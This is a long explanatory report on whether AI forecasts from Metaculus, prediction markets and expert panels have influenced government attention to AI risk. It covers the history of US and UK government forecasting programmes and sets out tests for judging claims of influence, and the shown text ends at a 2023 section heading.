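# Do prediction markets and forecasting platforms influence government attention to AI risk?

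## The forecasts, and how to tell whether a government heeded one

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give a probability or date for a future development, such as the year a machine will match people at most intellectual work or the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100. Thousands of people now make such forecasts publicly on websites, on betting exchanges and in researchers' surveys. Some of the people who produce and fund the forecasts hope governments will treat them as early warning of AI risk, meaning large-scale harm, up to human extinction, from misuse or loss of human control of advanced AI. Governments have paid more attention to AI risk since 2023. It is hard to establish whether the forecasts contributed to this, because an official can see a forecast and ignore it, quote one to support a choice already made, or act on one without ever mentioning it.

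Much of the forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) Other forecasters require more or less of a system before calling it AGI, and their dates differ accordingly.

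### Five sources of a number

On a forecasting platform, many people give probabilities for defined questions, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Metaculus, the best known for AI, combines its users' answers into a "community prediction", the median of their forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. Users earn scores instead of betting money, and the scoring rule rewards them for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

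Under the logarithmic rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gave probability *q* to the outcome that happened scores ln *q*, which is zero for complete certainty in the right answer and minus infinity for having called it impossible. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance and reports *q* expects a score of 0.2 ln *q* + 0.8 ln(1 − *q*), which peaks at −0.50 when *q* = 0.2. Reporting 50 percent to raise the alarm would lower her expected score to −0.69, and reporting 5 percent to seem level-headed would lower it to −0.64. But she receives her score only when the question resolves. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of 1 January 2200, so forecasters who want points sooner have reason to spend their time on other questions.

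In a prediction market, people trade on their forecasts instead of earning points for them. On Kalshi and Polymarket they buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 20 percent. A trader who thinks the true figure is 30 percent expects ten cents of profit on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Manifold works the same way with play money. Real-money winnings can be much larger than the prizes on forecasting platforms. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, from September 2026, reported that human entrants in a Metaculus tournament shared $5,000, while one developer of a forecasting AI had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

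Long time horizons also weaken the incentive to trade. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the bet resolves. A contract that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar in ten years returns about 1 percent a year, so even a trader who is sure of the outcome has little reason to buy it, and the price can be well below what traders believe. The review also warns that a rich trader with a stake in AI companies could deliberately move the price in a thinly traded market. The percentage on a market page doesn't show officials either problem.

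An expert panel surveys the same invited people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the expert group then included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The largest group of experts therefore studied policy for a living, which matters if one wants to treat the panel as a voice from outside the policy world.

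The panel's funder has a stake in the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The forecasts have not clearly favoured that cause, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of them fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The panel's reports give the median, the spread and a digest of the members' written reasons. The spread deserves more attention than it usually gets. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter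 at 30 percent or less.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 yet, and good scores on nearer questions may not show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, rewarded its 169 participants for both accuracy and persuasive argument. After months of structured discussion, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The scores therefore would not help an official decide which group to believe about extinction.

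One-off surveys reach far more specialists but reward accuracy least, since nobody follows up on individual answers. The usual reference is Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. When asked about the full automation of labour, respondents gave a median of 2116. A minister who reads a press summary of such a survey sees one year in the headline, and that year depends on which question the journalist chose.

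The last kind of forecast is the scenario, a detailed story of how the future might unfold, such as *AI 2027* from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. A few authors write them, and they risk only their reputations if events go another way. The more careful ones publish dated revisions, as the AI Futures Project did again in November 2026, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger thezvi. A scenario gives officials a sequence of events to plan against. Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat numerical forecasts the same way, since defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

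None of the five has a long record on AI, and forecasters have so far mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still guessed too low, as Todd says he did himself, while company heads slightly overestimated progress.

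The word "crowd" is also becoming outdated, because AI systems now make forecasts too. An AI system won the Metaculus tournament of summer 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. By December, Metaculus had a tool called Autocast that forecasts almost any question a user types in. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a session with the company's director of product that covered whether AI will kill 80 percent of humanity by 2100. An official can now get a probability of catastrophe in minutes without a crowd of forecasters.

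### What the two best-known Metaculus questions measure

The most widely cited forecasts come from two Metaculus questions, one on when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive and one on when the first "general AI system" will. On 30 October 2025, the site's estimates were 17 October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general system, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045 for the latter. The site also listed the number of forecasters, around 1,700 and 1,800 respectively, and "key factors" that users had voted on, with a Chinese war on Taiwan near the top. Both median estimates have moved by years since 2020.

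Few people who quote those dates also quote the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when a question is answered. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains the original text of the weakly general question under its earlier, more ambitious title. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question about the general system, reproduces that question's criteria. A single system must meet all four criteria in its column.

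| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test (judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges set out to unmask it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
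| Maths or code | Reaches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first answer |
| Acting | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

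Both questions define "a single system" loosely. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or to report its progress while it plays or builds. The weakly general question resolves on a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

The wording has also changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75 percent on every subject in the Hendrycks questions as well as the 90 percent average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of March 2026, requires only the average. Dropping the per-subject minimum makes the target slightly easier, and a reader who follows only the date cannot see that change.

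None of the criteria in the table measures danger. A model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen would not resolve the general question if it could not assemble a toy Ferrari. Sarma and colleagues argue that systems well short of AGI might pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion, and that AI companies' own safety rules respond to those specific abilities. They add that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys. An official could therefore read "2027" as the year dangerous AI will arrive, when it is a forecast of when a system will pass tests that include a pronoun puzzle and a 1984 video game.

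Metaculus does have questions about harm, but they attract fewer forecasters. In November 2025, 16 forecasters had answered a question on when an AI would gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment.

### Four levels of influence, eight stages of government

The weakest form of influence is *exposure*, which means an official saw the forecast. The next is *citation*, which means an official used it in public. *Attention* means the forecast changed what the government held hearings on or devoted time, staff or money to, and *decision* means it changed what the government did.

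Exposure is common and easy to achieve. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in Nextgov/FCW, a trade outlet for US federal technology officials, that experts thought superintelligent AI possible within a year. Ezra Karger, the corresponding author on the LEAP working paper, lists the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago as his address, so somebody there has certainly seen the panel's numbers, but that doesn't mean the bank acted on them. A higher level also doesn't require the one below it, since a minister can act on a forecast in a confidential brief that nobody ever cites.

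To see where a number could do more, it helps to know how an issue moves through a ministry. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which ran a contest in forecast-based policy advice in 2026, describes eight stages in central government:

1. Identification: somebody notices an issue in the world.
2. Amplification (the Centre calls it "oxygen"): campaigners, researchers or companies publicise the issue.
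3. Monitoring: officials start to follow it and discuss whether to take it higher.
4. Escalation: officials write to senior leaders.
5. Steer: the leaders tell them to drop it, keep watching or bring options.
6. Advice: officials set out the options and recommend one.
7. Decision: the leader chooses.
8. Implementation: officials draft the law, make the business case or open a consultation.

Forecasts enter most easily in the first three stages. A sudden jump in a median can attract notice, a date fits in a headline, and an official who monitors AI can check a web page once a week. At escalation, a forecast can supply the argument for urgency, but its source starts to become a weakness. Dardaman and Gupta (2023) observe in *Asking Better Questions* that many of the best forecasters are unknown and lack institutional backing, while established experts gain little by making claims that others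 can check. A minister also has to justify the number in public, and Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can do this for forecasts of extinction.

Most forecasts, even accurate ones, fail as advice because they don't show what each policy option would change. An official who reads that there is a 20 percent chance of a major AI-run cyberattack by 2030 still doesn't know how a proposed law would affect that chance. Sarma and colleagues name this as one reason decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They propose conditional forecasts, which would give the probability of the attack if the government passes the law and the probability if it doesn't. Markets seldom offer these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that an exchange has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, and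 that such questions attract fewer customers than sports.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments pass strict AI laws mostly after frightening accidents. Forecasters would then be right to give a high probability of catastrophe if strict laws pass, because the laws would be a sign that things were already going wrong. A hurried reader would conclude that the laws cause catastrophes.

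### Four tests for a claim of influence

When somebody says that a forecast moved a government, four checks help to sort the claim.

One test is whether the government's attention came after the forecast, since earlier attention can't have been a response to it. Passing this test is only weak evidence of influence, because Metaculus updates all the time and LEAP surveys its members monthly, so almost anything a government does will come within weeks of some forecast.

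A *trace* is a mention of the forecast by name in a document or statement, such as minutes, footnotes, testimony or speeches. A trace is enough to prove exposure or citation. The absence of a trace counts against a claim only where the records are open enough that one would expect to find it.

Something else that happened at the same time may explain the government's attention. The usual candidates are a new AI model, an accident, an election, lobbying, or a law in another country.

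The test of *dependence* is whether the government would have acted without the forecast. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Earlier drafts are the best evidence, because they show what officials intended before they saw the forecast. Officials' recollections are less reliable, because people like to remember having followed the evidence.

In an invented case, an energy ministry drafts a budget on 10 January with eight posts for a new AI security unit. On 3 March a forecasting platform's community median for the first AI-caused blackout of a city moves from 2034 to 2029. On 28 March AI agents break into a hospital network and shut it down, and the attack dominates the news. The minister asks for options two days later, receives written advice that quotes the 2029 date, and announces a unit with twelve posts on 20 April.

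The case fails on timing. The announcement came 48 days after the median moved, but the January budget shows that the ministry was planning the unit before there was any new forecast to heed. The case passes on trace, because the advice quotes the date. On alternatives, the hospital attack is an obvious rival explanation, and it accounts for the minister's sudden interest better than the change in the forecast does. So far, the evidence shows only that the advice cited the forecast.

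Now suppose a researcher finds a draft of the advice from 25 March, three days before the attack, that already recommends twelve posts and gives the 2029 date as the reason. The dependence test then gives different results for the unit and for its four extra posts. The unit would have existed anyway, but the extra posts probably would not, so the forecast reached the level of decision for those posts.

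### When the government moves the forecast

Government action can also influence forecasts, because forecasters read the news and what governments do is part of what they forecast. In March 2026, the Metaculus page for the first general AI system listed strong regulation of AI companies by the US government as a key factor, with 52 votes. Thezvi writes that if companies or governments act together to limit the pace of AI, "these timelines become longer". Some questions are directly about government action, such as one Dardaman and Gupta mention on whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. Any move in Congress ought to shift the median forecast on that question at once.

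The timing test can mislead when forecasters anticipate government action. If a legislature is drafting a strict AI law and a journalist obtains the text, forecasters may push their AGI dates back the same afternoon. When the law passes six weeks later, a chart will show the median moving before the government, even though the forecasts responded to the draft law and did not influence it. A shared cause can produce the same pattern. After a startling new model appears, forecasters may react within hours, while a parliamentary committee takes two months to call a hearing.

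Forecasters' comments are often the best way to tell whether a forecast influenced a government or the government influenced the forecast. The Metaculus page for the first general AI system had 650 comments by March 2026. If users attribute a jump in the median to a leaked bill, the bill moved the median.

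## 2001 to 2022: governments test crowd forecasting

Governments ran their own forecasting crowds long before forecasts about AI became news. In most of these trials, officials had paid for the forecasts and could look them up at work, which removed many of the practical reasons for ignoring them, but the US intelligence agencies still ignored them almost completely.

### The market that closed before it opened

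In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the US National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, to fund work on prediction markets. Field studies had found that such markets predicted elections, printer sales and the weather better than rival institutions did. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who helped design one of the projects, tells the story in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, where he paraphrases DARPA's first call for proposals, from May 2001, as "show us it works for problems we care about". Two small firms won grants. One of them, Net Exchange of San Diego, worked with Hanson and later with the Economist Intelligence Unit on what its president named the Policy Analysis Market.

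The market was to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Every quarter, traders would predict each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, and the extent of US military activity and financial involvement there, for a total of 40 predictions. The designers also planned predictions on US economic output, world trade, US military casualties and western casualties of terrorism. They had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for judging afterwards how unstable each country had been.

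The designers cared most about combinations of events. They wanted traders to forecast how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighbouring countries, and how all of this would affect the price of oil. Sarma and colleagues were still recommending such conditional forecasts to governments in 2026.

Combinations are hard to trade because there are so many. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible joint outcomes, and since the probabilities must add up to one, a full set of forecasts needs 255 independent prices. When Net Exchange let a dozen students trade combinations for real money over a few days, they made about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tried an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so traders never have to wait for someone who wants the opposite bet. In laboratory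 tests, six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and the combinatorial market maker was the most accurate mechanism tested.

Hanson's best-known rule for such a program turns the logarithmic score into a trading system. A trader who moves a price from *p* to *r* collects *b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and pays *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) if it doesn't, where the sponsor chooses *b*. If *b* is $100, a trader who moves a price from 20 to 30 percent wins $40.55 or loses $13.35. If she believes the true chance is 30 percent, she expects a profit of $2.82. The sponsor pays for this, but on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50 percent it can't lose more than *b* ln 2, or about $69 when *b* is $100, however many people trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reported a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which a market that used this rule was more accurate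 than one that matched buyers with sellers.

The Policy Analysis Market had a subsidy budget of $50,000, so its designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. They had considered running the market inside government, but agencies faced legal problems in making conditional payments to one another, and even before the market drew criticism, no single agency was strongly interested in taking part. So the designers opened it to the public.

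Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project on 28 July 2003, days before registration was due to open (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". He objected that terrorists could bet on attacks they were planning, to make money or to mislead the authorities, because the website promised traders that DARPA would not see their identities or funds. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel on learning that a Pentagon website offered contracts on his overthrow. The 9/11 report had shown the week before how much basic intelligence work the agencies had neglected, and both senators thought the money would be better spent on that work.

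The objection about profit was weak, because bets of a few tens of dollars could not finance a terrorist group. The objection about deception was stronger. Net Exchange had run laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start, but the participants could not cause the events being predicted.

People still dispute whether the senators described the market fairly. Hanson says they falsely claimed that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks, and Net Exchange's president told MSNBC (2003) that "this isn't really a terrorism market". None of the planned main contracts concerned a particular attack. But the website's sample screen showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile strike as examples, and, according to Science News, the developers invited users to suggest further topics and speculated that these might include terrorist attacks and assassinations.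 Two months earlier, DARPA had described the research to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel. Wyden said at the press conference that he and Dorgan had relied only on the website, and its contents made their reading understandable.

The Pentagon gave way by the next morning. John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that he had contacted the programme's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to drop it (Mark 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). Hanson complains that in the intervening day, nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could just remove the offensive parts.

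The market belonged to an office under John Poindexter, whose other main project, Total Information Awareness, would have searched commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. Wyden had already been fighting that project for months. The Senate had voted to end the office's funding, the House had not, and the two were about to reconcile their positions. Robert Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, notes that DARPA made the front pages twice that year, both times disastrously. The outcry explains when the market was cancelled, but the market might well have lost its funding a few months later anyway, as Poindexter's whole office did.

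Wyden said DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the Policy Analysis Market itself, though the administration was asking for $8 million more over two years for the wider programme. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) noted that a commercial betting site was soon taking bets on whether Poindexter would keep his job until the end of August. The market did not cover AI, and no official ever saw a forecast from it, so it does not reach even the level of exposure.

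Government interest in prediction markets continued in other forms. Net Exchange talked of relaunching the market privately, according to Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003). Inkling Markets, a firm that two former consultants founded in 2006, sold prediction-market software to companies, and Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) lists the Defense Department and several unnamed intelligence agencies among its clients. In 2010, the intelligence community built its own large market on a classified network, where analysts traded points. The organisers said they used points to avoid conflicts of interest. The classified network also kept the market off the public internet, where senators could have found it and criticised it as gambling.

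### A tournament with a clear winner

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, asked several research teams the same questions about world affairs, mostly geopolitical and economic ones, in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. It scored their daily forecasts between 2011 and 2015 and compared them with a control group's. The teams could recruit anyone and combine the answers however they liked. Instead of trading, their forecasters typed in a probability, which is easier than working out what to buy.

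The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project's more than 20,000 volunteers made over a million individual judgments on nearly 500 questions, which IARPA asked over four years. The project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. It beat the other university teams by 30 to 70 percent, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years.

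Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute the result to training forecasters in habits such as starting from base rates, grouping them into teams, and above all using an algorithm that gave the best forecasters more weight. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, explains the reasoning behind the weighting in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. He treats each judgment as the truth plus a random error plus a bias. Averaging many judgments cancels the random errors, and it also cancels much of the bias if the forecasters differ enough in their sources and ways of thinking. Averaging only the judgments of the more accurate forecasters does better still, but picking the single best forecaster did not work well.

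The project's statisticians then pushed the pooled forecast away from 50 percent, on the theory that each forecaster is cautious because they hold only part of the evidence, while the group holds more of it. For example, a weighted average of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. If the forecasters all had the same information, this adjustment would only make the forecast overconfident, so its size has to be estimated from past questions.

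The project became famous for the claim that its amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to secrets. Tetlock and Gardner make the claim in general terms. The usual figure, 30 percent, comes from a 2013 column by David Ignatius in the *Washington Post* and compares the best volunteers with the average of the analysts. This comparison is uneven because the project chose its superforecasters, the top 2 percent of thousands of people, for their scores. The analysts' forecasts came from the intelligence community's own market, where participants picked their questions and had not been selected for accuracy. It is still impressive that amateurs did this from public sources, but the result cannot show how they would have done against the written assessments that presidents and ministers receive.

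The project had very little influence. The agencies circulated its training module to analysts, so officials did adopt part of the method. But Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national-security professionals who knew the programmes, and none was aware of any attempt to put the polls' output into a finished intelligence report. Officials were at most exposed to the forecasts, which covered world politics and economics, not AI risk.

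### The intelligence community's own market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 and over its life took an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, several hundred of whom traded regularly. It is the best test so far of whether officials use crowd forecasts, because the forecasters were their colleagues and the prices were on the network they already used.

The market's accuracy is hard to compare with that of ordinary intelligence reports, because the reports rarely give numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give a made-up example of the typical style, in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one armed group will confront another, a statement no outcome could prove wrong. To make the comparison, they turned passages from 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 forecasting questions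 and posted these on the market. They then asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state what probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth. For example, if the market gave 70 percent to something that happened, the typical report would have implied about 59 percent.

The result depends on those five readers, who also gave their own opinions before and after reading. To check their judgements, David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, went back to the data and calculated Brier scores for all of the judgements in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019).

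| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own opinion before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probability the reader found in the report | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for news since publication | 0.238 |
| Reader's own opinion after reading the report | 0.150 |

As the readers interpreted them, the reports were no more accurate than answering 50 percent every time. A single reader forecasting alone, before opening the report, was as accurate as the market. This counts against the explanation Stastny and Lehner would give, that the crowd is wiser than the reports. Mandel concludes that the readers mixed their own beliefs into their interpretations, and that this made the interpretations less accurate. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the ones they attributed to the reports, and readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also attributed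 less accurate forecasts to the reports.

Mandel's point damages the claim that the market beat traditional analysis, but it doesn't show that the market performed poorly. His most striking number, 0.150, deserves some caution because its advantage over the market could be chance (*p* = 0.087), and because Stastny and Lehner report that reading did not make the readers more accurate on average. Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied later that year in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. A clean test would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, as Mandel proposed, but the agencies rarely create opportunities for one.

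The market closed because no agency took lasting responsibility for it, not because of this dispute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had launched it with IARPA, which develops new methods and hands them over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, took the market on for a while and then gave it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. That is one report for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts.

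The interviews, from 2021 and 2022, help explain the low number. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles. One said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible", and another suspected that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Fourteen said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and twelve said people didn't know how accurate the tools were. One former analyst had thought the market's users were "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job".

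Only two interviewees cited a lack of transparency as an obstacle, which is surprising because an unexplained number is hard to defend to a superior. The wording of the question may explain this. Samotin and colleagues identified obstacles mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which invites talk of budgets and sponsors. When they asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were. The interviewees also came largely from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting projects, so the sample includes few officials who never thought about the market.

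Many interviewees agreed that a senior champion could have saved the market. One imagined a high-ranking reader who demanded to see "the crowdsource box" in every report. Matheny likewise says that working analysts liked the tools and thousands of them took part, but that such an activity fades without senior protection and a dedicated budget. He says the most enthusiastic users were analysts with a hard question who wanted to see whether colleagues thought, for example, that a conflict in Kashmir was becoming more likely, and why. They used the market to compare views, and the probability that ministers were supposed to value was mostly a by-product.

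Measured by the four levels, the market had plenty of exposure and a few citations, all in classified documents. Samotin and colleagues found no case in which it changed a decision. One interviewee recommended that supporters collect a few such cases, arguing that two or three good stories would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy. The published accounts describe questions about countries and conflicts, but none about AI risk.

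### Do officials respond to the number at all?

One interviewee argued that few high-stakes foreign policy decisions depend on whether a probability is 20 or 40 percent. If she is right, better forecasts would rarely help policymakers, and that would be enough to explain the market's failure without blaming the bureaucracy. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the three interviewers, had already tested two parts of this claim with other colleagues.

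US intelligence analysts express probability with seven approved phrases, and "likely" covers everything from 55 to 80 percent. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Mellers, Tetlock and two co-authors rounded 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament to match such phrases. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. A good forecaster's distinction between 60 and 75 percent is therefore informative, and it is lost when both are reported as "likely".

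*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments in which national-security professionals judged proposals for risky actions. Some participants read the uncertainties in words and others read them as numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather further information first. This is the opposite of a common fear in the intelligence world, that a percentage looks scientific and makes leaders reckless.

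In a companion experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the effect was strongest among the worst estimators. This supports having people with a record of accuracy produce numerical estimates for officials to read, which is what the tournament and the market offered.

The experiments are limited because participants had to respond to the number they were shown, whereas the officials in the interviews could leave forecasts unread. The results do establish that the indifference of the interviewees' superiors was not inevitable. They also suggest that a well-presented forecast is likely to lead first to a request for more information, which this report counts as attention but not yet a decision. None of the scenarios dealt with AI.

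### Platforms for governments, and the first questions about AI

The British government started later than the American government but has sustained its effort better. Its intelligence analysts launched the forecasting platform Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and Matheny says that the IARPA work prompted it. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and that about 200 of the forecasters took part regularly. Thirty to forty questions were open at any time, and forecasters could use only public information. Because the forecasts contain no secrets, analysts can share them more easily across departments and with allies, which avoids a problem the Americans had debated. But the rule also prevents officials from using secret information, which is their advantage over the public.

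Civil servants wrote Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts, so the government was certainly exposed to them. Matheny reports that working-level analysts love the platform, but the American market was also popular with analysts, and that did not help. Public accounts do not link any Cosmic Bazaar forecast to a minister's decision, but the platform is internal to the intelligence profession, so the lack of a public link is weak evidence either way. Its public reputation rests on geopolitical questions, and AI risk has played no visible part in it.

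Crowd forecasting's link to AI came through Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University after leaving IARPA. CSET studies technology for people who make security policy, and in 2020 it opened a public forecasting site, Foretell. One early exercise asked where the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley was heading. That question is too vague to score, so the staff broke it down into measurable indicators, asked the crowd to forecast them, and read the forecasts together as a sign of the general direction. This approach addresses the interviewee's complaint that forecasters preferred "asking things that can be measured" to asking what policymakers needed to know. Its weakness is that somebody must decide which indicators represent the big question, and no score can show whether they chose well.

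In 2022 Foretell moved to the University of Maryland and became INFER. RAND, by then led by Matheny, later took it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The site's questions regularly covered AI, semiconductors and US competition with China. In the early years, the AI questions were mainly about competition between countries. An official who read the forecasts would have learned about investment, export controls and military contracts, but little about accidents or loss of control.

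Matheny's career is the best available evidence of how far these forecasts reached within government. He had run IARPA, and he served in the Biden White House while the site he had helped make possible was in operation. When *Statecraft* asked what he would do with full authority over forecasting in the US government, his first proposal was to put the National Security Council's key questions on a market or forecasting platform. He said that staff there work under such time pressure that they hardly read, and that a formal joint assessment takes months. He had wanted a quick way to ask a crowd what would probably follow if the United States did a particular thing: "I would have loved access to a tool like that." The Policy Analysis Market's designers had put such conditional forecasts at the centre of their plan in 2002, but Matheny still did not have them twenty years later.

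Outside national security, COVID-19 created an urgent government need for forecasts. In 2021 and 2022, Metaculus worked with the Virginia Department of Health and modellers at the University of Virginia on a series of forecasting tournaments called Keep Virginia Safe. The questions covered what the department wanted to know, such as how cases and hospital admissions in the state would develop, and they resolved within weeks or months, so forecasters could learn from their errors. Because the department took part, it was clearly exposed to the forecasts. Showing that they influenced its decisions would require evidence that a staffing plan or vaccination schedule, for example, changed after a forecast arrived, and that the department's existing epidemiological models would not have led to the same change.

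Markets that nobody in government had asked for did worse. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with weekly contracts on vaccinations and case numbers. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, wrote in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that they attracted an average of $8,000 each, which he considered too little for a credible price. One contract on whether Germany's cases would exceed a threshold in the last week of December 2021 traded at 3 percent a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases then exceeded the threshold. No hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted the prices.

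Schwarz is also critical of his former employer, Metaculus. He considers its forecasts well calibrated but of "minimal institutional impact" after more than ten years. He now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial reason to think the older methods have had enough time to prove themselves. He does credit Metaculus with one clear case of influence, on his own plans. In February 2020, he read its forecasts about the new virus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

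## 2023: how AI extinction risk reached heads of government

By 2022, government-funded forecasting crowds were answering questions about wars, elections and chip exports, but hardly any about AI catastrophe. Forecasts of AI catastrophe came from outsiders, who published them where any official could see them. Within about ten months of 2023, a US president, a British prime minister and the president of the European Commission all took up the dangers of advanced AI. The forecasts might have contributed to this, so the order of events matters.

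### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

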